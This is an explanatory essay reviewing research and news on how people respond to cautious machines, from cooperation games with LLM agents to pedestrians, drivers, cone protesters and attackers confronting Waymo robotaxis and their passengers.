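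The researchers gave each agent one of three characters. A "cooperative" agent aimed to help its partner, a "selfish" one aimed only to raise its own score, and a "fair" one balanced both aims, slightly favoring itself. Students who knew their partners were machines cooperated with the fair agents about as much as other students cooperated with people. They cooperated significantly less with the cooperative agents, and less still with the selfish ones. The journal version, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, reports the same pattern.

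The cooperative agents almost always cooperated, as a cautious car almost always stops. Students rated them as more trustworthy and likable than human partners but still exploited them, cooperating with them less than with people. The result also suggests that lower cooperation with machines isn't confined to Western countries, whatever explains the Japanese figures.

The fair agents sometimes promised to cooperate and then didn't. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve relating students' cooperation to how often agents broke their promises. On this curve, students cooperate about 32% of the time with an agent that never breaks a promise, about 37% with one that breaks 18% of them, and about 16% with one that breaks nearly all of them. The experiment did not vary promise-breaking on its own, and the agents also differed in what they wrote, so occasional broken promises may not have caused the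 small increase of about five percentage points.

Expectations about other people may have mattered more. Wang and colleagues asked the students to guess how often other participants in the same condition cooperated, and paid a bonus for correct answers. The average guess was 54% for those playing with fair agents, 39% with cooperative agents and 37% with people. These guesses predicted a student's own cooperation better than any other perception the researchers measured. Students playing with cooperative agents were split over whether others would return the agents' cooperation or exploit it.

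Conversation can also greatly raise cooperation. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a chatbot, without knowing which round would be the last. One exchange of messages before the first round raised cooperation from 49% to 84%. Once people could chat, they cooperated with the chatbot at least as much as with another person. They still used different strategies with the chatbot than with another person, and many made the selfish choice against a chatbot that had opened by cooperating. In a repeated game, people can also cooperate to benefit themselves in later rounds, so a high rate of cooperation doesn't mean that they felt they owed the chatbot anything.

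Two smaller studies disagree about whether a partner's label affects cooperation. In *Experimental Exploration* (2025), 30 people played against language-model agents that the researchers presented as a human, a rule-based program or a language model, and cooperation differed with the label. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that in groups whose members received only anonymous, combined feedback, the group's behaviour predicted cooperation but the partner's label did not. People in these groups couldn't see what each member did, so they couldn't exploit any one member's kindness.

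### From games to streets and shops

None of the experiments in the 2021 study involved a car, and 56% of participants in the game Chicken yielded to the AI. LMU Munich's announcement of the study, *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, therefore goes well beyond the evidence when it concludes that drivers who would let another person go first would refuse to do the same for a self-driving car.

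The stakes were also lower than on the street or in a shop, since no participant could lose more than a $2 bonus and nobody could be hurt. On the street, people may fear injury so much that a difference in guilt has little effect, at least until they are confident that the car will stop. In a shop, a false claim on an expensive item could earn a hundred times what a player gained in the Trust game. A larger prize could tempt people to cheat human staff as well, which would narrow the gap between what people take from staff and what they take from machines, even as total losses grew.

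The players were anonymous, couldn't see each other, and had no one else watching, so several ordinary restraints were missing. A pedestrian who holds up a robotaxi may have to face its passenger and the drivers behind it. A customer claiming a refund usually gives a name and may want to buy from the same shop again. However, Karpus and colleagues note that a self-driving car can't give anyone an angry look, and an empty one has no passenger to do it.

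The players also knew for certain whether their partner was a machine. People can usually see that a robotaxi has no driver, but a customer may not know who is answering a chat. In earlier repeated games that Karpus and colleagues cite, cooperation collapsed once people learned they were playing a machine. But Wang and colleagues found the same main pattern when they left their students unsure, so knowing for certain may matter less when the machine can talk.

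The sample may matter too. Almost half of the people who logged in to the 2021 experiments failed a comprehension test, so the results describe those who understood the payoffs and could see them on the screen while they decided. Someone stepping off a kerb doesn't see the payoffs listed and may act from habit. The Trust game probably applies best to situations where the machine has already given way, such as when a car has visibly stopped or a chatbot has offered a refund, because the person then knows what the machine has done and only has to decide whether to take more.

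### What a field test would need

People may push in front of a self-driving car because doing so is safer than pushing in front of a human driver, or because they care less about delaying the car. A field test would have to separate these reasons, so it could not simply compare robotaxis with ordinary traffic.

To limit the effect of fear of a collision, researchers could study a situation with almost no danger, such as a car waiting to join a slow queue from a side road. They would use the same car throughout, without conspicuous sensors, and have it wait and move the same way each time. The driver would be visible on randomly chosen occasions and hidden on the others, so that the seat looked empty. If fewer people let the car in when it seemed to have no driver, fear of a collision would not easily explain the difference. Adding a visible passenger on some occasions would test whether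 people are more willing to let the car in when they can see who would lose time.

Video alone would not show what drivers intended, so the researchers would also need to stop some of them afterwards and ask whether they had noticed the empty seat and what they had expected the car to do. Repeating the test over several months would show whether people take more as they learn the car's policy. Running it in both Tokyo and an American city would show whether the difference between the countries also appears outside a game.

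The test would need more encounters than the games had players. Researchers need about 220 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in the American Prisoner's Dilemma, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. Karpus and colleagues had about 100. If only 5% of drivers refused to let in a car with a visible driver and 7% refused a car without one, the test would need about 2,200 encounters in each condition.

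A shop could run a similar test by randomly assigning customers to a chatbot or an employee, with the same script and refund rules for both, and telling customers which one they have. It would then check a random sample of claims from each group against delivery records and returned goods. Counting approved refunds would not be enough, because people with honest complaints might also find it easier to ask a machine.

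## Pedestrians and drivers who push in front of self-driving cars

Most people who step or drive in front of a self-driving car never explain why. Riley Rojas, the Austin driver who jumps ahead of Waymos at stop signs, is an exception, but her account is a single anecdote. The InsideEVs report has "It's Not Just Her" in its headline but quotes no other driver who does the same.

Rojas also says that Waymos usually wait longer than they need to at stop signs, so some of what she describes may be ordinary impatience. Barry Brown, who studies how self-driving cars deal with people, describes a similar hesitation in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), where the cars pause at four-way stops and then set off at the same moment as another car. A driver facing a car that hesitates like this has to go eventually, regardless of her attitude toward self-driving cars.

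Other people complain that the cars don't stop when they should. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) collects public comments. One commenter says that driverless cars "outright fail to yield to pedestrians in crosswalks", and another describes a Cruise car running a stop sign. These are anecdotes too, and they come from people with a grievance, but they show that some people who live among the cars don't expect them always to stop.

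Stories like these can show that people exploit self-driving cars, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens, because videos of someone outwitting a robotaxi attract viewers and people rarely post about letting one go first.

### One pedestrian steps out

In a hypothetical case, a robotaxi approaches in the near lane of a street with one lane in each direction, travelling at 20 miles per hour, or about 9 metres per second. A pedestrian at the kerb sees the sensors on its roof and the empty driver's seat, and steps off when the car is 20 metres away. She walks at 1.5 metres per second, close to the average at zebra crossings in research that Rasouli and Tsotsos cite. The other figures are invented.

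While she stands at the kerb, the car's software has to allow for her either staying there or stepping out. Once she steps out, it predicts a conflict, because the car would reach her in 2.2 seconds and she needs 2.3 seconds to clear the 3.5-metre lane. If the car starts braking after half a second and slows by 3 metres per second every second, it stops about 2 metres short of her.

A pedestrian who steps out in front of a robotaxi instead of waiting for it to pass saves about three seconds. The robotaxi loses about five seconds if it stays put until she reaches the far kerb and then accelerates gently. If it speeds up again as soon as she leaves its lane, it never quite stops and loses only about a second and a half. Any driver close behind loses about as much time as the robotaxi does, so with three cars following, the four vehicles could lose about twenty seconds in total.

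A pedestrian who steps in front of a robotaxi gains more in heavy traffic, because the stopped robotaxi also holds back the cars behind it, and she doesn't have to wait for them to pass. But it doesn't stop traffic in the far lane, where the next car probably has a human driver.

### Questionnaires and virtual streets

Camara and Fox cite a questionnaire by Deb and colleagues (2017), a video analysis by Madigan and colleagues (2019) and Millard-Ball's model as evidence that pedestrians may take advantage of a vehicle's caution once they understand it. A questionnaire records what people expect they would do, video shows what people did but usually not why, and a model shows what follows from its assumptions.

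Rasouli and Tsotsos note that critics of questionnaires point to biased answers, dishonesty and poor memory. Another problem with surveys about self-driving cars is that many respondents have never encountered one. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of how pedestrians respond to automated trucks, summarises several such surveys. In one, 493 people in Australia were more willing to cross in front of automated cars. In another, of 589 people in China, those who trusted the cars more were more willing to cross. Someone who trusts a car to stop might plan to exploit it, or might just feel safer crossing.

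Virtual reality lets researchers watch people cross the road without endangering them. Tran, Parker and Tomitsch (2024), in *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, examined 31 such experiments. Only five had the car slow down in every trial. In 22, the car sometimes yielded and sometimes drove on, which kept participants watching it. Most of these experiments therefore provide little evidence of what people do once they have learned that a car always gives way. Deb and colleagues had warned that participants who expect the car to stop every time might step out at once instead of acting cautiously.

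Two of the experiments compared automated cars with ordinary ones and found little difference. In one, by Chen and colleagues, participants mostly judged the gap between cars as they would in ordinary traffic, but the cars never yielded, so there was no caution to exploit. In the other, by Velasco and colleagues, people were no more inclined to cross in front of an automated vehicle than an ordinary one, although those who recognised it as automated trusted automation more.

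Lee, Rhee and colleagues (2020), in *Gentlemen on the Road*, had 37 people in South Korea cross a virtual street in front of automated cars that yielded quickly, yielded slowly or didn't yield. Crossing in front of a large vehicle took an average of 10.6 seconds when it didn't yield and 8.5 seconds when it yielded quickly. With a medium-sized car, the difference was only about half a second. Some participants said afterwards that they had made riskier decisions, but they were also more likely to let a car that yielded go first, which looks more like courtesy than exploitation. All the cars were automated, so the experiment can't show whether people would have treated a human driver differently.

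Experiments on virtual streets probably exaggerate how boldly pedestrians act, since Tran and colleagues note that people take more risks when nothing can hurt them. They may also miss crowd effects. None of the 31 experiments had several pedestrians dealing with one car, so none could show people following each other into the road until the car was stuck.

Familiarity with a self-driving car can make people bolder even when they aren't trying to take advantage of it. *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (2020) tested 19 people with a real automated car and gave nine of them a ride in it first. Those nine then accepted more risk when crossing in front of it, probably because they had seen it drive competently, although the groups were too small to confirm this.

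### Video of cars that stop and people who misread them

For "The Halting Problem" (2023), Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied 18 hours of footage of real streets from 70 YouTube videos. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one of their examples. A family of four stood at the kerb of a residential street with no crossing. A self-driving car slowed down and the two adults waved it on, but it stopped beside them for 11 seconds. When they started to cross, it moved off, and they jumped back onto the pavement.

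The family had tried to give way. They and the car each lost more than 11 seconds, and nobody gained anything. A short clip of them stepping in front of the stopped car could still look like exploitation.

A stopped machine easily confuses people because it gives few hints about why it stopped. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes an airport cleaning robot that halted in front of a couple and a mother with her child. They couldn't tell whether it was letting them pass or was stuck, so they walked around it on both sides, and it then started and stopped unpredictably. A machine's movements can also be unclear. In Vice's *Driving is social, autonomous cars aren't, argues computer scientist*, a Google car creeps forward at a four-way stop to show that it intends to go, but it moves too little for the other driver to notice.

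Brown and his colleagues' footage is good evidence of how these encounters go wrong, but it can't show how common they are, because enthusiasts filmed the drives and chose what to upload. In The Conversation's *Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting*, the researchers describe how the cars tend to stop in the middle of the road as soon as they perceive a problem. This tendency may therefore cause some of the delay that people blame on bullying.

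### One driver cuts in

A car in moving traffic has less time to respond than one approaching a kerb. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) reconstructs a case from Waymo's recordings. A driver in the next lane, 12 metres ahead of a Waymo and travelling faster, sees room in front of it and begins to move over. The Waymo's software treats the sideways drift as a sign that the other car may be about to enter its lane.

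The driver brakes as he enters the lane. The gap is 7.6 metres, and the Waymo is closing it at 3 metres per second. When he finishes merging, 2.5 seconds after he began, the gap is 5 metres and the Waymo is closing it at 4.4 metres per second, a rate at which it would hit him in 1.1 seconds. If he holds his speed, the Waymo has to slow by at least 1.9 metres per second every second to avoid hitting him. Three seconds later, both cars are travelling at about the same speed, 5.5 metres apart.

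This is still close, so the Waymo will probably drop back further. If it keeps a gap of two seconds at 50 kilometres per hour, and the other car is 5 metres long, it loses about 2.4 seconds. The drivers behind it lose up to the same amount. The driver who cut in gains about 2.4 seconds if he would otherwise have merged behind the Waymo, or several minutes if he would have missed his exit. He is also in more danger than the pedestrian was, because he relied on the Waymo to brake with about a second to spare.

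### Do drivers leave self-driving cars less room?

In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), researchers in the Netherlands, tested how human drivers respond to a car that looks self-driving. They put a fake lidar and a "Self-driving" sticker on a Toyota Prius for some runs and removed them for others. The same professional driver drove every run. When the car was disguised, he held the bottom of the steering wheel so that his hands were harder to see.

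Eighteen men took part, each in his own car. The participant waited in a parking area as a Prius approached at 40 kilometres per hour, and lowered his hand at the last moment he would still have pulled out in front of it. The time left before the Prius reached him was his critical gap. The gaps were significantly smaller when the Prius appeared to drive itself. Participants also pulled back in more closely after overtaking it, but they didn't follow it any more closely.

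The team then told some participants that the self-driving car avoided risks and predicted other road users accurately. Their average critical gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds. Another group read that the car sometimes failed to detect its surroundings, and their gaps didn't change significantly. Participants who trusted the car more tended to accept smaller gaps.

Soni and colleagues suggest that drivers may exploit the technology. But at 40 kilometres per hour, a 7.6-second gap is about 84 metres, and a driver who pulls out that far ahead may not force anyone to brake. Nobody in the test pulled out, and most of the participants were highly educated men working in technical fields. The test is good evidence that the label changed these drivers' judgement, but weaker evidence that they would push in.

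*In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) reports a simulator experiment that found no such change. Thirty people decided whether to overtake a slow car on a rural road while another vehicle came towards them. In one session, they knew the oncoming vehicle drove itself. In the other, they believed the experimenter was driving it, because he sat beside them at a disconnected steering wheel. The same program controlled the vehicle in both sessions.

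Across 3,438 decisions, participants were slightly less likely to overtake when the oncoming vehicle was automated, but the difference could be due to chance. The study's margin of error allows for an increase of at most about 12% in the odds of overtaking. However, the oncoming vehicle was at least 240 metres away, and participants didn't respond even when it braked hard, so they may not have been able to see how it was behaving. An overtaking error can also cause a head-on crash, which a cautious oncoming vehicle can't always prevent.

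Mohammad and colleagues point out that the studies that found smaller gaps had told participants how the automated car would behave, while the studies that found no difference had not. This would fit the idea that people have to learn a policy before they can exploit it. That idea doesn't fully explain the Dutch result, because Soni and colleagues' participants accepted smaller gaps before they had read anything about the car's behaviour. They may already have had their own expectations.

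In the largest comparison from real traffic, Alhuraish and colleagues searched 25,906 recordings, each about nine seconds long, for drivers changing lanes in front of a Waymo or another nearby car.

| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins found | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.6 m | 9.6 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

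The typical driver who cut in left a Waymo two metres less room than they left a human driver. The difference was about the same among cases with similar speeds. But the closest cut-ins, where a driver depends most on the other car to brake, were more common in front of human drivers. If people were exploiting the Waymos' caution, one would expect these cut-ins to be more common in front of Waymos.

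Even the two-metre difference is provisional, because this preprint's figures conflict. By one of its measures, the drivers who cut in were typically 6.9 kilometres per hour faster than the Waymo, so the gap was growing and a short one was less dangerous. But elsewhere the preprint reports that the Waymo was travelling at least as fast as the other car in 91.4% of cases. It also gives 12.1 metres as the median smallest distance during the manoeuvre, which can't be right if the median gap on entering the lane was 7.6 metres. Waymo published the recordings in 2021, so they show how drivers treated an older version of its cars, when the public knew less about them.

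Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that Waymos leave more space in front of them. That space may draw in drivers who would have moved over wherever they found room. These drivers benefit from a predictable habit of the car, but they could do so without noticing that it is driving itself.

### Telling exploitation from trust, curiosity and impatience

An impatient person would push in front of any car, whether or not a human is driving it. To test whether impatience is the cause, researchers need to compare how often people push in front of self-driving and human-driven cars at the same place and time, as Alhuraish and colleagues tried to do. If the rates are equal, people aren't pushing in because the car is self-driving.

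Overtrust is harder to separate from exploitation, because in both cases the person expects the car to stop. Lee and colleagues describe overtrusting pedestrians as people who stop monitoring the car and let it come too close. Someone exploiting the car has more reason to watch it, since she needs to know that it has detected her. Head movements could therefore help distinguish the two, though a confident exploiter might not look either.

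In an experiment described in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024), people driving behind an automated Chevrolet Bolt felt more comfortable and kept closer than behind a human driver. In a Chinese field test of ten drivers, summarised by Soni and colleagues, those who believed in the technology also followed more closely, while sceptics stayed further back. Following closely doesn't gain a driver a place in the queue or make the car in front yield, so these drivers probably just trusted the automated car not to brake suddenly.

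People who step out to see what a robotaxi does will probably tire of it after a few tries, while those who step out to save time have a reason to continue. Recordings from the same street over a year or two could show whether the behavior mostly fades or persists, if researchers know when the operator changed its software. Some people also step out to annoy. Rasouli and Tsotsos raised the possibility that pedestrians would deliberately make self-driving cars change course, much as people had already harassed robots in shopping malls.

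None of these signs shows intention directly. Researchers can get closer to it by interviewing people right after recording them, a method Rasouli and Tsotsos describe. But people may not admit to exploiting the car, and some won't know why they stepped out.

### The gridlock forecast in 2026

Millard-Ball's 2016 forecast has not come true, but it was about 2050, when most cars would drive themselves. Robotaxis are still a small minority of the cars in the cities where they operate, which alone could explain why pedestrians haven't taken over the streets.

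When self-driving cars are scarce, pedestrians can rely on their caution even less often than the cars' share of traffic suggests. On a two-lane street, a pedestrian can safely count on caution only if the next car in each direction drives itself. If robotaxis arrive at random, this happens one time in 10,000 when they make up 1% of traffic, one time in 100 at 10%, one time in four at 50%, and about four times in five at 90%. Pushing in could therefore stay rare for years and then spread quickly.

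Even frequent pushing in wouldn't bring today's fleet to a halt. In the earlier invented example, each robotaxi met 50 pedestrians a day. If all of them stepped out in front of it, the car would lose about eight minutes a day. Delays would matter more in a dense city centre. A car travelling at 20 miles per hour covers a kilometre in just under two minutes, and ten pedestrians who each delayed it by five seconds would lengthen that trip by almost half. That is still closer to the slower but viable cars that Millard-Ball expects than to gridlock.

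Habit may also keep people from pushing in front of self-driving cars. The drivers in Mohammad and colleagues' simulator treated self-driving and human-driven vehicles alike, and pedestrians who have spent decades waiting for cars may keep waiting without thinking about who is driving. But the smaller gaps in the Dutch field test suggest that a label and a little information can shift such habits within a day, so habit is more likely to delay the change than to prevent it.

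The cars have also changed. *Some places have driving so chaotic that robots face a challenge*, a blog post, argues that always yielding would be a problem for self-driving cars and that Waymo learned this early at four-way stops. If Waymo's cars are now more assertive, drivers and pedestrians have less to exploit than the 2016 model assumed. The absence of gridlock doesn't show how much this matters, because there are too few self-driving cars to cause gridlock even if they always yielded.

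Poor measurement could hide a small effect on traffic, but hardly a paralysed city. Brown told the University of Copenhagen in 2023 that the cars' performance on the road was a well-kept trade secret. A delay of a few seconds looks like ordinary congestion to everyone except the operator, whose logs record what the car was waiting for. Researchers can fill the gap with simulation. *Incorporating behavioral adaptation of human drivers in predicting traffic efficiency* (Reddy, Raju and colleagues, 2025) does this for drivers at T-junctions, but the delay a simulation predicts depends on the behaviour it assumes.

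Driverless cars have caused some traffic jams that had nothing to do with pedestrians. Brown described how fog in San Francisco made the cars overreact, stop and block the road. A city's count of stationary robotaxis would therefore include both these failures and stops caused by people pushing in front of the cars.

The small number of self-driving cars is the best supported of these explanations, because Millard-Ball's own reasoning implies little disruption while most drivers are human. The evidence so far suggests that some drivers leave self-driving cars slightly less room, but it doesn't show that more pedestrians are stepping out in front of them. A better test would follow one dense neighbourhood as robotaxis rise from a few per cent of its traffic towards half, using the operators' logs to measure how often people step out and how many seconds each encounter delays the car.

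## Stopping a robotaxi with a cone or a body

A pedestrian who pushes in front of a robotaxi usually delays it by a few seconds. A traffic cone on the hood, or a person who refuses to move, can hold it for much longer. Some people have blocked robotaxis to get at the passengers.

### The Week of Cone

Safe Street Rebel, the anonymous group that used traffic cones to stop driverless cars in San Francisco in 2023, had been campaigning against ordinary cars for years. According to Vice's *‘Week of Cone’*, it formed during the pandemic to keep roads such as the Great Highway free of traffic, and its members saw robotaxis as one more way for companies to fill the city with cars. The group also said robotaxis blocked buses and emergency vehicles and were a "surveillance nightmare".

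City officials shared some of these complaints. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the fire department had logged 66 incidents since May 2022. The fire chief said the cars had run over hoses and blocked fire engines.

Although the protest relied on the cars' caution, one member of the group also complained that the cars were becoming less cautious. The member told Vice that the cars used to stop completely before a crosswalk when someone was there, but now inched into it in a way that felt menacing.

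They had found the method by chance. Some members out walking one night saw a stalled car with a cone on its hood, and couldn't tell whether the cone had stopped the car or someone had put it there afterwards as a warning. They tried a cone on a working car, and the car stopped.

In early July 2023 the group announced a "Week of Cone" ahead of 13 July, when the California Public Utilities Commission planned to vote on expanding the two companies' paid service. A video told viewers to find a cone, place it gently on the hood and make sure the car was empty. One of the group's tweets had about 4.6 million views four days after the announcement, according to Mission Local (2023). The outlet's reporter accompanied four members on 8 July.

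They stopped three cars that evening, and about ten on their best night of the week. They kept away from bus stops and from cars in the middle of an intersection, because they wanted to provoke people without disrupting the city. They also tried to avoid cars with passengers, but the windows were sometimes too dark to see through, and a woman inside one Waymo swore at them as they tried to put a cone on it. After that, they called "clear" to each other once they were sure a car was empty.

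Cruise told Vice that the cones had no significant effect on its service, which is believable given the size of the fleets. Based on KQED's figures, the companies had roughly 400 cars on the streets at night. If ten of them each lost half an hour, the fleets would lose five of their 3,200 driving hours in an eight-hour night, or less than 0.2%. This estimate leaves out the cost of sending staff to each car and the delay to anyone stuck behind it. San Francisco's transport agency, which had itself complained about stalled robotaxis, said it didn't endorse anything that might disable more of them.

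Waymo described the coning as vandalism and said it would report interference with its cars to the police. Vice asked the company how placing a cone could be vandalism, since California law defines the crime as defacing, damaging or destroying property. Waymo had not answered when Vice published its article.

Although the protesters had drawn a great deal of attention, the commission voted 3 to 1 in August to let both companies carry paying passengers at all hours. Later that month the state's Department of Motor Vehicles made Cruise halve its fleet, but it did so because one of the company's cars had collided with a fire engine.

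### Why a cone stops the car

The protesters suspected that a cone on the hood partly blocks the view of the lidar on the roof. A radio transcript published by LAist also says that the cone confuses the sensors. Mission Local instead reports that the cars treat cones as a sure sign of an emergency. If so, the sensors work properly and the software misinterprets what they detect. Waymo told Mission Local that this was incorrect, but neither company told KQED why the cones stop the cars.

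The best-sourced explanation is more general and comes from Cruise, which told Fortune (2023) in January 2023, months before the protests, that its cars sometimes "enter a fail state" and pause for a long time when they are unsure of the safest path. Cruise was talking about unplanned stops in general, so its statement doesn't show how a cone affects the sensors or the software. Under either account of the cone, the car could stop for this reason, because a car that can't see past an object or misreads it can't confirm that a path is safe.

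The cone's position may matter as much as its appearance. A car can wait for an ordinary obstacle to move, or steer around it, but a cone on the hood moves with the car. Putting a cardboard box of the same size on the hood would be a good test. If the box also stopped the car, the stop could be explained without any special meaning of cones, but if only the cone did, the cause would more likely be how the software interprets cones.

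A human driver would get out and lift the cone off. Remote assistance staff can't, and the car's software may reject any path they suggest. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society speculates that this may have happened during a power cut in San Francisco. The company has to send a technician to a coned car, as The Truth About Cars' *SF Residents Disable Autonomous Vehicles With Traffic Cones* points out. The protesters found that company staff could arrive within ten minutes.

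Removing the obstruction may not be enough to get a car moving. In 2024, a Waymo in San Francisco stayed stopped after two men blocking it walked away, and it drove on only after the passenger contacted support. A car stopped by a cone might also need someone to restart it or confirm that it is fit to drive. This is a guess, since KQED mentions only the removal of the cone, but the precaution would make sense if the software can't tell whether an object on the hood has damaged a sensor.

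### Passengers who cannot drive away

The passenger in that Waymo was Amina Green, a technologist and writer. She was waiting at a red light on Mission Street when a man stood in front of the car. He left, came back with a friend, and they demanded her phone number. The standoff lasted a few minutes, according to KQED, while the car's screen displayed a message that help was coming.

In January 2026, a man crossed the road in front of a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other passengers, then doubled back and began screaming at them. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and said he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. The passengers called the police and Waymo's support line. Waymo's support staff would not direct the car away with someone so close and told them they would be fine with the doors locked. Fulop didn't think it was safe to run, because the man was trying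 to open the doors.

The attack lasted about six minutes. Bystanders began to cheer the man on, which distracted him, and the car drove off once he had moved far enough away. Police arrived shortly afterwards. Griffith writes that the police report supported Fulop's account, and that Waymo called the incident unfortunate but a "rare occurrence".

Four months later, two men stopped a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson at a traffic light in the city's Marina District. One of them grabbed the bumper, and the car stayed still while they climbed on it and smashed its windows. Remote support declined Watson's request to move the car, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026), which summarises a San Francisco Chronicle report. Watson said he feared they would kill him. He reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*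 (Barmann, 2026) reports that the attack lasted about ten minutes and that Watson had no way to sound the horn.

The men who harassed Green appear to have exploited the car's caution by standing in front of it until they gave up. Fulop's attacker may have been too angry to plan anything, but the car's policy of yielding kept his targets within reach. In every case, passengers bore most of the consequences of the car's yielding, though they had no say in how cautious it should be.

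Some passengers still prefer a robotaxi to a car with a driver. In Los Angeles in May 2025, five men on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo carrying Anders Sorman-Nilsson, an author and speaker. They banged on the windows and demanded that he open up, then left after about five minutes. Sorman-Nilsson told Griffith that he had felt safe because the car's cameras were recording the men, and a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. Green also felt safer in a Waymo than with a ride-hailing service, where drivers had watched videos at the wheel or made her uncomfortable. Fulop, however, stopped using Waymo for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy.

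The three of them are weighing different dangers. A taxi driver can drive away from an attacker, but can also escalate a fight or be the person the passenger fears. We can't tell from three people's impressions which danger is greater, and the two who felt safer were behind locked doors until the people outside gave up.

### Telling an attacker from a bystander

After Fulop's case, SFist asked whether the car should have tried to get away even if it might have hit the attacker or a pedestrian. To allow this, the car's software would have to distinguish attackers from people who are merely nearby. Attackers are so rare that even very accurate software would mostly flag people who weren't attacking the car.

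Suppose that the invented fleet from the discussion of chicken, which meets 150,000 pedestrians a day, meets one attacker a day. If its software recognised 95% of attackers and mistook only one harmless person in 10,000 for an attacker, it would make about 15 mistakes a day and catch about one real attack. If one mistake in a thousand injured someone, the fleet would injure five or six harmless people a year to free roughly 350 carloads of passengers, most of whom would probably have been unhurt anyway.

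The car could be set to act only when a passenger has also called for help. This would remove most of the mistakes, since someone crossing the road rarely frightens passengers. The remaining mistakes would be the hard cases, where someone could frighten the passenger and also be classed as a threat by the software, such as a drunk man leaning on the hood or a person banging on a window to warn that a tyre is on fire.

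Passengers could also abuse such a policy. If a call for help made the car push through people, someone late for a flight could falsely report an attack when a crowd was crossing slowly.

Recognising violence would not have helped Green either. The men in front of her car waved and asked for her phone number, which might look the same on camera as asking for directions. Harassers would also have a reason to avoid violence if cars stopped for people who stood quietly but drove away from people who punched windows.

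### Ways to get a passenger out

A car can leave through empty space without identifying who is an attacker. It only has to detect whether anyone is in the way, as it does on every ordinary street. Waymo's refusal to direct a car away while someone is nearby is stricter than that, because a person can stand beside the car without blocking the road ahead. Protecting bystanders unavoidably conflicts with freeing passengers only when every way out could bring the car into contact with someone.

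Reversing is one way to use that space. The Autopian's *Creepy Video Shows Men Block Waymo Driverless Taxi To Harass Woman Inside* suggests that a human driver in Green's position might have reversed, changed lanes or veered around the men when they weren't directly in front. Such moves should work best against one or two people on an empty road, before anyone takes hold of the car. They would not have helped Sorman-Nilsson, who had men on all sides, and at a red light another car is often behind. Attackers who learned that robotaxis reverse could also put someone behind the car.

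Creeping forward is riskier. One of Watson's attackers was holding the bumper, and both climbed on the car, so even a slow start could have thrown someone under a wheel. The risk is lower when a man is only standing in front of the car, because he can step aside and the car can stop again if he doesn't. But a car that creeps toward anyone in its way would also bring back the behaviour Safe Street Rebel found menacing.

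Giving passengers control would let someone who can see what is happening make the decision. Waymo's software doesn't let riders take over during an incident, and its rules forbid them to touch the controls or sit in the driver's seat. The ban makes sense because the passenger may be drunk, unable to drive or too frightened to notice a person behind the car, and an attacker who got in could take the wheel. A button that let passengers request that the car leave by any clear path would avoid most of these problems, because the software would still check for people before moving.

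Green suggested the simpler option of sitting in the driver's seat so that people outside would think someone was driving. This might deter a harasser who would hesitate in front of a human driver, but the same rules forbid it. She also suggested sitting in the back behind tinted windows, which would hide a passenger from harassers but also from protesters trying to spare occupied cars.

Remote driving would let someone calmer decide whether to move the car. An employee watching the cameras could probably tell Fulop's attacker from a passer-by more reliably than software could. Tesla's remote operators can already drive its cars faster than most people can run for long. But a camera may miss someone crouching by a wheel, an attacker can cover it, and a poor connection could delay the command to brake. The employee would also have to accept responsibility for moving a car with people around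 it, which may be partly why Waymo's staff declined to do so for Fulop and Watson.

Alarms do the least harm when the car mistakes a harmless person for an attacker. Sounding a horn or siren, or having an employee speak through a loudspeaker, may annoy that person but doesn't risk running them over. An operator could therefore let passengers set off an alarm freely, though Watson couldn't even honk. It is unclear whether noise would drive an attacker away. Bystanders' shouting did distract the man who attacked Fulop's car, but they were cheering him on, and an alarm could draw a similar crowd.

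Police can use force against an attacker without endangering other pedestrians, but they need time to arrive. The attack on Fulop was over before they came. For most passengers, the police matter mainly as a deterrent, and how well they deter attacks depends on whether attackers are charged.

### Prosecutions, company policy and the missing count

Robotaxis record the people who attack them, which should make prosecution easier. In July 2024 San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with 17 counts of vandalism against Waymos, and he pleaded not guilty. CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing 17 Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco's Tenderloin* reports that the cars' cameras captured every incident.

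In August 2025, the same office charged another man over four incidents. In the first, he allegedly dived onto a Waymo's hood and put a cone on its sensors. In the last, he allegedly stomped on the windscreen until it caved in, with a passenger inside. All four charges were for vandalism, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *MAN CHARGED IN CONNECTION WITH MULTIPLE VANDALISM INCIDENTS OF WAYMO VEHICLES* (2025). In July 2026, Los Angeles police arrested a man on suspicion of vandalism after he climbed onto a stopped Waymo and pulled pieces off its lidar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shirtless man arrested after police say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo* (2026).

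Vandalism law covers damage to a car, so it does little about someone who only stops one. In Denver, where Waymo began offering rides in September 2026, its investigators had linked one man to about 30 attacks by late November. He would stop his Toyota in front of a Waymo, set cones around the Waymo so that it couldn't leave, and throw eggs. Waymo sought charges over seven of the incidents, but a deputy district attorney called it a civil matter, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*. A spokesman said the office saw no crime because there had been no damage.

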